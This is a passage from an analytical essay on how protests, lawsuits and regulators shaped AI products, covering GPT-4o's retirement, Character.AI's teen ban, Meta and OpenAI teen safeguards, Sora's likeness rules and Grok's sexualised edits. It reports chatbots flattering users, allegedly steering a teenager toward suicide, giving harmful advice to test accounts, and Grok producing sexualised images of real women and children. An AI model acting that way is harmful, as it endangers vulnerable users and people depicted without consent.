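The 0.1 percent figure makes the remaining group look smaller than it was. To Vima points out that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people. Most users also had no subscription, so they could not have chosen GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers. OpenAI could afford to lose the revenue from some of them, but they were also the customers who cared most about GPT-4o.

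The group had shrunk partly because the replacements were better. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. This gave the company a commercial reason, besides the protest, to make its new models warmer. Someone who had liked GPT-4o for brainstorming could reasonably switch to GPT-5.2, but someone who missed Rui could not. Both kinds of user had protested together in August, but after the improvements those still protesting were probably mainly the second kind, whose attachment was what worried OpenAI.

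OpenAI's legal risk had also grown. It restored GPT-4o before Raine's parents sued, but by February 2026 a California judge had combined thirteen lawsuits over harm from ChatGPT into one case, according to Keegan in *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control*. Keeping the model would have risked more lawsuits and forced OpenAI to explain why it still sold a model that its own officials thought was hard to make safe. Press coverage had also become less helpful to the protesters. King found that media attention makes companies more likely to give in to a boycott, but stories about GPT-4o's devoted users now often mentioned the deaths too. Harrison Dupré (2026) put the lawsuits in the headline of *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*.

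The lawsuits probably don't fully explain the retirement, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for about three months after the seven November filings, and it routinely retires old models. It retired GPT-4.1 on the same day, and GPT-5.1, one of the two models that the protest had helped to shape, followed on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI would probably have retired GPT-4o at some point in 2026 even if nobody had sued. The legal and safety risks gave it a reason not to make a second exception for the model, and low usage made it easier to refuse.

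## Companion chatbots, teenagers and erotic chat

Users themselves asked for GPT-4o back, but when the users are teenagers, the complaints come mostly from parents, who want companies to restrict or remove a companion feature. Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI all did so between 2024 and 2026. Courts and state officials were involved almost from the start, so the effect of outrage is harder to isolate here than in the disputes over terms of service.

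### Character.AI and the parents' lawsuits

Character.AI, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, lets people create chatbots with distinct personalities and share them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, became deeply attached to its characters and had sexual conversations with them before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October.

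On the day of the lawsuit, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Such changes take more than a day to build, so the company was probably already preparing them, perhaps because it knew a lawsuit or bad press was coming.

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. One said that after their son complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. Within days, Character.AI announced more safety features, but it still let teenagers talk to the characters for as long as they liked. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a link to a suicide prevention line, a reminder after an hour of chatting, and controls that would show parents how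 long their children spent on the site and with which bots.

The pressure grew in 2025. In May a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's lawsuit, and more families sued in September. That month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots, limited children's use of them and made money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but it can open an investigation based on the answers.

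On 13 October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors using such chatbots.

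Character.AI announced its own ban on 29 October. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. The ban would affect about 10 percent of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In the meantime, Character.AI limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day. They could still use other features, such as making interactive stories with the characters.

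The company attributed the decision to news reports and "questions from regulators" about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers, "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism pointed out that the company did not mention the lawsuits or any internal safety research in the announcement.

No law required the ban, since SB 243 allows minors to use companion chatbots. One day earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had announced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors, but Character.AI must have been planning the change for longer than that. The first lawsuits had led the company to add filters and reminders. It imposed the ban only after a judge let Garcia's case proceed and the FTC started asking questions. Litigation was probably the strongest pressure, because every teenager who kept chatting was a possible future plaintiff. In January 2026, Character.AI and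 Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

### Checking ages, and what happened next

Character.AI's ban on minors depends on its ability to recognise them. The company first analyses data about the account, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). If the system suspects that a user is under 18 and the user disagrees, they can submit a selfie. If that fails, an outside company, Persona, asks for an identity document, which Character.AI says it never sees. As the deadline arrived, users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported that nothing had changed, and some American adults never saw a check. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how well the checks would work.

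Little is known about what happened to the teenagers who lost access. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that a year later, about 2.1 million of the platform's more than 21 million US accounts still belonged to registered minors. That figure does not show how many of the accounts were active, and it excludes any minors who had given a false age.

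Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The ban was at most a small part of its troubles. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying figures that 404 Media found in the court papers, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Its chief executive said it had always struggled to make a profit. Teenagers who chatted for hours without a subscription may well have cost the company more than they brought in, which would have made the ban easier to accept.

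The bankruptcy led to another dispute, over what would happen to the chats. The first bidder, a day-old company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million for the platform and its users' conversations. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected and asked the court, at a minimum, to exclude children's conversations from any sale.

On 2 December, eight days after California announced the coalition's objection, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million and would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The company probably gave way to officials who could fight the sale in court, rather than to general outrage. The court still had to approve the sale, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. The buyer says it will maintain Character.AI's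 safety standards, but how long it keeps the ban on open-ended chat may depend on what state laws require of a new owner.

### Meta's rules for talking to children

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document about how the company's chatbots could behave. The rules had allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of the Reuters report. Meta confirmed the document was real but said the examples in it were mistakes that contradicted its policies.

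Meta deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play after Reuters asked about them but before the story appeared, so the prospect of public outrage was apparently enough. Private pressure had achieved less when Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about its chatbots in September 2023. In a new letter, Senator Markey's office treated the timing of the revision as evidence that Meta had no real regard for child safety. Senator Hawley's office (2025) said that Meta had retracted the passages "only after Meta got CAUGHT". Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg the day after the report and also opened an investigation. Later that month, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children.

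Two weeks after the report, Meta announced interim rules. It said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also said it would limit teenagers to a smaller group of AI characters. Outrage was probably the deciding factor, because no court had ruled against the chatbots and California had not yet passed its law, although politicians' reactions made the risk of regulation obvious.

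In January 2026 Meta went further and announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters in its apps worldwide until a new version with parental controls was ready, though they could still use its general assistant. Outrage over the Reuters report explains this second step less well, because five months had passed. New Mexico's child safety case against Meta was about to go to trial, and many other states had claims against the company over social media. *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta later agreed to an $18 billion settlement that included changes to its platforms. Those cases were mainly about social media, but Meta had good reason not to give a jury a fresh example involving chatbots.

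### OpenAI and the Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it for months about suicide. He died in April 2025. His parents alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI later denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards.

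OpenAI admitted on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it released on 29 September. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice and memory. The parent cannot read the conversations but may receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs that the teenager is in serious danger.

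The lawsuit almost certainly determined the timing, but it is hard to say whether OpenAI feared the court or the public more. The complaint quoted Adam's conversations with ChatGPT at length, and those quotations horrified people. No judge had ordered a change, and any verdict was far away.

Parental controls help only if a parent sets them up and the teenager agrees to link accounts. On 16 September, the day Adam's father testified before a Senate subcommittee, OpenAI therefore also announced a system to estimate users' ages. It introduced the system globally in January 2026, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout*.

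OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system predicts a user's age using the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of their account. This prediction can override the date of birth the user gave. An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error with a live selfie or an identity document, which Persona checks and deletes within seven days. No such remedy exists when the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, since the teenager has little reason to report the mistake.

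In August 2026 OpenAI combined its protections for teenagers in ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17 that limits self-harm content and romantic or sexual chats (Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). Common Sense Media, a group that studies and campaigns on children's use of media, tested it within weeks and found that some of the promised guardrails did not work properly (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The group called the product an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa) describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no alert during deliberately high-risk conversations.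 Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail, but parents who trust the alerts may be less watchful than parents who have none.

Legal pressure on OpenAI continued after its concessions. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached minors toward self-harm, and that Texas filed its own suit nine days later. Mills adds that New York and California enacted further child safety laws on AI that month.

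### The plan for erotic chat

OpenAI planned to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions for adults while tightening them for teenagers. On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December, on the principle of treating adults like adults. There was clearly a market for this, since Replika's subscribers had protested when they lost erotic role-play and the rival chatbot Grok already had a "spicy" mode.

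The announcement came seven weeks after the Raines sued, and many people objected. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust OpenAI's age checks. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at the company, argued in *The New York Times* that OpenAI should first prove it had dealt with the mental health risks. Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*), and he kept the plan.

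OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to early 2026. In December Altman told staff in a "code red" memo to focus on improving ChatGPT itself. In March OpenAI delayed the feature again, saying it had higher priorities and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*).

OpenAI's advisers warned that erotic chat could encourage unhealthy emotional attachment and pointed to suicides linked to chatbots, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026). The same entry notes that failures in age verification could expose millions of minors to explicit content. ChatGPT has so many young users that even a fairly low error rate would let many of them through.

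Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, attributed the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI confirmed the hold. According to TechSpot, the company said it was part of refocusing on other products, the same reason it had given for closing its video app Sora that week. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

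OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since it was cutting other projects. But a company that has merely run out of time would usually set a later date, and the internal opposition helps explain why OpenAI did not. The public outcry in October had not stopped the plan, and no law prevented OpenAI from offering erotica to adults. But people whose work, advice or money the company needed could stop it. The lawsuits may have influenced them too, because OpenAI would have been selling a more intimate chatbot while defending itself against claims that ChatGPT had fostered dangerous dependence.

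### How young people use chatbots

The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media in April and May 2025, using a sample designed to be nationally representative. Seventy-two percent had used an AI companion at least once, and about half used one regularly. Of those who had used one, roughly a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends, but 80 percent spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. A single survey cannot show whether companions made anyone lonelier or happier.

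Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts posing as vulnerable 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ortutay reports that ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour but then often gave detailed, personalised advice anyway. The group also sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's service for developers and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 answers harmful.

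The test shows that a teenager who wanted dangerous advice could get it without much skill. But the group wrote the prompts to find failures, so the 53 percent is not an estimate of how many of teenagers' conversations are harmful. The developer service also did not tell the model that the user was 13. The group ran the test in the summer of 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls or age prediction.

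Some evidence suggests that chatbots also help, though it is mostly users' own opinion. Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025. About 13 percent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93 percent of those found the advice at least somewhat helpful. People can find advice helpful because it is good or because it flatters them, as GPT-4o's users had shown. In its assessment of Character.AI, Common Sense Media acknowledged at least two studies suggesting that companions may ease loneliness, but warned against treating this as established.

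### Would a ban make isolated teenagers worse off?

*Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) begins with a teenage girl lying awake at 2 a.m., worrying about a friend. Few adults are available at that hour. Banning teenagers from using chatbots takes away one source of comfort without providing another, and teenagers with nobody else to talk to may lose the most. Some might move to a service with weaker guardrails. Others might lie about their age, and the chatbot would then treat them as adults.

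In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans. She argues that age verification and content restrictions had already proved ineffective on social media. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce inconsistent rules that burden companies without protecting children.

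Supporters of stricter limits reply that companies should bear the burden of proof. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, told Huamani and Ortutay that society had got social media "all backwards" by releasing it first and looking for harm afterwards. Isolated teenagers may also be the most likely to become dependent on a companion, so missing it would not show that it was good for them.

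The worry that a ban will push teenagers to less careful services is a better argument against one company's ban than against a law that covers all companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies instead of voluntary commitments. This duty would apply to the service a teenager moves to as well as the one they left, although it would be hard to enforce against small or foreign operators. It could also allow a supervised chatbot that helps the girl at 2 a.m., provided its maker could show it was reasonably safe.

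## Likenesses and characters used by default: Sora 2 and Muse Image

OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September 2025 along with Sora 2, a model that turns written prompts into short, realistic videos with sound. Users, who at first needed an invitation, watched one another's videos in an endless feed like TikTok's. Many of the people who appeared in the videos had never used the app, and some were dead. Most of the trouble that followed came from OpenAI's decisions about which people and characters users could put in videos without permission.

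### Who had to give permission

OpenAI was strictest about living people. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, ruled out generating public figures from text and said that OpenAI would block videos of any real person who had not opted in. People opted in through a feature called cameos, filming themselves from several angles, recording their voice and choosing who else could put them in a video. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they could withdraw permission at any time and delete any video they appeared in, including other people's unpublished drafts. They could also ask for details of their appearance, such as always wearing a fedora.

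Copyrighted characters were available unless their owners opted out. OpenAI told studios and talent agencies about this shortly before the launch, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it treated "likeness and copyright distinctly", according to Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI’s Sora promises ‘unprecedented realism’ in AI-generated videos*. OpenAI refused blanket requests, so a studio could not protect everything it owned at once (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*). Users could depict dead public figures without permission. The system card does not mention dead public figures or copyrighted characters.

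| Who or what appears in the video | Rule at launch | Rule by late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | Opt-in, through cameos | Opt-in, with stronger guardrails |
| Dead public figures | Allowed without consent | Allowed unless their representatives object |
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Close to opt-in, by OpenAI's account |

Users soon made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform and of Sam Altman grilling Pikachu. The videos probably embarrassed OpenAI, but its rules allowed them unless the characters' owners had opted out. OpenAI's policy did not allow videos of living people who had not agreed to appear, but its guardrails failed to block videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*.

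The two rules were also hard to apply separately. A character from a live-action series has an actor's face, so a model that readily produces the character may well produce the actor too. OpenAI had tested its filters on thousands of prompts designed to defeat them, and reported that they stopped 98.4 percent of sexual content involving someone's likeness. It published no such figure for ordinary videos of people who had not consented.

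The talent agency WME told OpenAI that all its clients were opting out, although the living ones should not have needed to under an opt-in policy. OpenAI may have caused some of the confusion. Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out* relays a Hollywood Reporter article in which agencies accused the company of misleading them by telling some rights holders that they had to opt out and telling others the opposite.

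### The retreat on characters

In *Sora update #1*, published three days after the launch, Altman promised copyright owners "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in rule for likenesses. Owners would decide how users could depict a character, or forbid it altogether. OpenAI would also try sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. Altman said many copyright owners were excited about this "interactive fan fiction".

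The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, issued a statement on 6 October that already referred to OpenAI's promise, although Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* presented the change as a response to the association. The association insisted that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not the rights holders' (MPA, 2025). According to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*, Altman said that he had changed the policy after talking to stakeholders, and that people had reacted differently to real videos than to the idea of them.

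OpenAI also had a legal reason to retreat. On launch day Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said the company was "opening themselves up to lawsuits", noting that Anthropic had just agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had pirated (The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025)). Illustrators had been just as angry about ChatGPT's Ghibli-style pictures six months earlier and had got nothing, probably in part because copyright does not generally protect a style, though it does protect characters such as Pikachu. The studios' complaints were therefore also a warning of lawsuits, and it is hard to say how much the outcry would have achieved without that threat.

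Users then protested the new limits. One wrote on Reddit that copyrighted material was "the only reason this app was so fun", and another blamed "leftist ideology". They were right that the filters at first blocked far too much. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* found that the app rejected Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, who are in the public domain, and a prompt for Dracula hanging out in Paris.

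Stability AI had loosened its filter within two weeks when users complained in 2022, but OpenAI kept its policy on characters. Sora's users had less leverage, because any who left would free up some of OpenAI's computing power. Altman had written that people were generating far more videos than expected, often for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money" from them.

Altman's promise did not satisfy Japan's government, although he had specifically praised the country's creative work. On 6 October the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Six days later Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, said on television that the government had asked for an opt-in system, payment for rights holders and a way for them to have videos deleted. According to The Japan Times (2025),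 he said OpenAI had complied with the deletion request.

On 27 October CODA, a trade body for Japanese publishers, studios and other rights holders, asked OpenAI in writing to stop training on its members' work without permission. CODA said that much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese works. It also said that Japanese law generally requires a company to get permission before using such works, so letting owners object afterwards is no defence. Altman had offered rights holders control over Sora's output but had said nothing about its training data.

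### Martin Luther King Jr. and Bryan Cranston

Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and acting out racial stereotypes. Other popular subjects included Princess Diana, Malcolm X and Robin Williams, whose daughter Zelda begged people to stop sending her AI clips of him. She called such videos "disgusting, over-processed hotdogs" made out of people's lives, according to Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*. King's daughter Bernice also asked people to stop.

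On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced that OpenAI was pausing videos of King. The company said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reported that representatives of other dead people could also ask OpenAI to exclude them.

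The free speech argument has some merit, because historians and satirists do not normally ask a dead politician's grandchildren for permission, and a strict opt-in rule would let families veto unflattering but truthful portrayals. But a system that relies on objections works best for people with a well-organised estate. Rosenberg, in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, argues that it leaves families to search the internet for abuses that OpenAI could have prevented.

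OpenAI probably faced less legal risk over the King videos than over characters. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that publicity and defamation laws vary by state and may not always cover deepfakes, so a company might see "little legal downside" in waiting until someone complained (NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*). California protects a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, but this depends on where the estate is based. The pause is therefore better evidence than the change on characters that public anger constrained OpenAI, although it covered only one man. Defending those videos against King's own children would have been very awkward for OpenAI.

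Four days later OpenAI settled its dispute with Cranston, who had reported the videos of himself to his union. SAG-AFTRA (2025) published a joint statement with him, OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association. In it, OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its guardrails and promised to deal with complaints quickly.

OpenAI had included the opt-in rule in its system card on launch day, as the joint statement acknowledges. Some news reports still described the rule as new, and Sean Astin, the union's president, said he was glad that OpenAI had "committed to using an opt-in protocol". Cranston and his union got OpenAI to enforce the rule better. This was useful because the original guardrails had not protected even a famous actor, but outsiders could not easily measure the improvement.

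Astin also said that the policy "must be durable" and that he wanted such protections written into law. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*, all the signatories endorsed the NO FAKES bill, which would ban unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. The bill would set one national standard in place of state laws, which vary widely and don't exist in some states. Companies could then no longer drop their opt-in rules at will, and people without a powerful union would have legal protection. The bill would not help the owners of fictional characters such as Pikachu, who depend on copyright.

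OpenAI had supported the bill since its introduction in 2024, before anyone complained about Sora, so its endorsement was not a concession. A company that already requires consent may also welcome a law that makes its competitors do the same.

Some people were happy to appear. Jake Paul, an influencer and boxer, let anyone use his cameo, and Rosenberg reports that the resulting videos drew more than a billion views in six days. Paul then revealed that he had invested in OpenAI. Few people have that financial incentive, but his case shows that an app can attract a large audience with the likenesses of people who have agreed.

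### Disney's licence and the end of Sora

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI and Disney announced a three-year licence for more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars. Users of Sora and ChatGPT would be able to put Mickey Mouse or Darth Vader in their creations from early 2026, and some of the videos would appear on Disney's streaming service. Disney (2025) said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants to buy more shares later. The licence covered only animated, masked and creature characters and excluded actors' faces and voices, so it avoided the problem Cranston had raised.

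Only two months earlier, the studios' trade association, which includes Disney, had accused OpenAI of letting infringing videos spread. The licence suggests that the retreat on characters had a real effect, because Disney would have had much less to sell if Sora's users could still use its characters for free. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee. The two companies announced the deal before they had negotiated the final agreements.

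On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shutting Sora down, and it and Disney began winding down their partnership. The app closed on 26 April, about seven months after its launch, which made OpenAI's concessions over Sora irrelevant. OpenAI planned to keep the version for developers running until 24 September, according to 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day*.

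In November, the campaign group Public Citizen had demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, calling its release hasty (Fortune (2025)). But OpenAI kept the app running for more than four months after that. A spokesperson explained the closure to Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, by saying that demand for computing was growing and that the Sora team would now work on simulating the physical world for robotics.

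The reported figures support that explanation. Sora cost OpenAI about $1 million a day, while its users fell from about a million to around 500,000, according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. That is roughly $2 a day for each user, or $60 a month for someone who opened the app daily. A ChatGPT Plus subscription, which included a limited number of Sora videos, cost $20 a month. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic and wanted its scarce computing power for coding and business products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* adds that the company had reportedly moved Sora's share of computing power to a new model, code-named Spud, before announcing the shutdown. The Sora team had proposed a video model for ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided that training another one would cost too much.

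Backlash could still have contributed by making the app less fun. Users complained of this when OpenAI restricted characters, but downloads did not collapse immediately. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* reports 2.5 million downloads in October and 3.2 million in November, after the new limits, followed by 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. The new Android version could have hidden some loss of interest, and downloads measure how many people tried the app, not how many kept using it. People may also have got bored, since many apps lose most of their users once the novelty wears off.

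The Wall Street Journal also found that OpenAI had run into copyright problems and that some people inside the company feared Sora's low-quality videos would damage its brand, so reputation probably played some part. But they worried more about the quality of the videos than about the rights of the people in them, and OpenAI might well have kept the app anyway if it had made money.

OpenAI loosened its rules on likenesses the day before it announced the shutdown, which is perhaps the best evidence that complaints about likenesses did not cause it. At launch the company had restricted uploads of photographs showing real people. On 23 March, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said that users could now turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they declared that everyone pictured had consented. OpenAI promised especially strict guardrails for these videos, but it now accepted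 the uploader's word instead of a recording by the person shown.

Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, told Field that he did not miss Sora but was angry that things seemed to change only for business reasons. He thought six months of Sora had already left people used to doubting whether what they saw online was real, and that closing the app would not undo that.

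### Muse Image and Google Earth

In July 2026 Meta began letting users generate pictures of living people who had not opted in, which OpenAI's policy had never allowed. Muse Image users typed @ and the name of any public Instagram account, and Meta's chatbot generated a picture based on that account. Meta suggested using the feature for birthday cards and jokes about group trips. People who did not want to appear had to find a switch in the app's "Sharing and Reuse" settings, according to Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*.

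Hannah Einbinder, an Emmy-winning actor, told her Instagram followers to turn the feature off. On 9 July SAG-AFTRA gave its members the same advice and called the default "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment". Meta removed the feature the next day, and the union welcomed the decision.

Meta kept everything else, including Muse Image in its chatbot and, on Instagram, a new editing tool and more than 30 AI effects for Stories, the short posts that disappear after a day. The chatbot also accepts photographs, so someone could presumably still save a picture from a public account and upload it. The withdrawal made using other people's pictures less convenient, and Meta no longer encouraged it.

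It also did not help people whose likenesses fraudsters were already using. Neal Shah, who researches care for older people, told Fox Business that AI-generated advertisements showed him promoting dementia supplements he had never endorsed. He had reported them to Meta repeatedly, but they stayed up. Such fraud does not need an official feature, so there is no single feature that an angry public can demand Meta turn off.

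Google withdrew a feature even faster later that month. It added its image generator, Nano Banana, to Google Earth on a Thursday and removed it the next day, after people had used it to fake a nuclear plant in Iran, refugees at the American border and a bomb crater beside a hospital in Gaza (The Next Web's *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*). This dispute was about false evidence rather than the use of people's likenesses or fictional characters. People use Google Earth to see what a place looks like, so a fake made there could seem more believable and make them doubt the genuine images too.

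Google had its own strong reason to protect the product, much as it had no wish to defend Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers in 2024. New European rules requiring companies to label AI-generated images were also about to take effect on 2 August. They probably do not explain the withdrawal, because Google could have labelled the images without removing the tool.

### Why Meta repeated the default

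SAG-AFTRA had told OpenAI nine months earlier that opt-in was the only acceptable way to handle likenesses. Meta's only public explanation for not using opt-in is that it wanted to offer "a useful creative tool" and give people control.

Meta's feature needed pictures of a large number of people. A birthday card generator is useless if the friend whose birthday it is has never opted in, and few people would have opted in, because most leave their settings alone. OpenAI could start with a handful of willing users because Sora was a new app where people came to make cameos. Meta was adding a feature to a network where hundreds of millions of people already had pictures, and an opt-out default made all the public pictures available on the first day.

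Meta may also have thought that people with public accounts had already accepted some reuse of their pictures. It had relied on a similar idea when it trained AI on Europeans' public posts, and was eventually able to proceed with an opt-out. But letting a company learn from millions of photographs is rather different from letting a stranger make a new picture of a particular person. People can imagine the second much more easily, and they know who might do it to them.

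Sora's history was not a clear warning for Meta, either. OpenAI's loose rules on characters had helped the app reach the top of the App Store, and the company lost little when it tightened them. About two months later, Disney agreed to become OpenAI's partner. Someone at Meta who looked only at those results could have concluded that an unpopular default brings attention and is easy to withdraw. Sora closed because it was expensive and too few people used it, so Meta could not have learned much about consent from the closure.

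Commercial pressure probably made Meta more willing to take the risk. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Muse Image and its video counterpart would "dramatically expand the universe of content", and raised Meta's spending plan above $130 billion. A company spending that much on AI wants people to use it quickly, and a default that requires no action from anyone is the quickest way to achieve that.

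Retreat was easy for Meta, and it gave way in three days, perhaps because it had also upset people it depends on. OpenAI does not rely on illustrators and film studios for its customers, but Instagram needs users who post publicly. Those users could protect themselves by making their accounts private, without leaving Instagram or losing touch with their friends, and Meta would then have less to show everyone else.

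## Grok and sexualised images of real people

Six months before Meta launched Muse Image, X already let users make pictures of people who had not agreed to it. Elon Musk owned both X and xAI, the company that developed the chatbot Grok. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature that used Grok to alter real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Many people used it to show women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or sexual poses.

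### Why the abuse spread

Apps that undress people in photographs have existed since about 2019, but their users still have to find an audience for the pictures. On X, a user could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the edited picture in the same public conversation, where the woman and her followers could see it. The request stayed next to the result, so anyone reading the conversation saw what to type and that it worked.

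Grok typically refused to make nudes but agreed to show people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The article adds that regulators had not previously held social networks responsible for unlawful material posted by users. X had little basis for blaming only its users, because Grok had helped make the pictures and published them itself.

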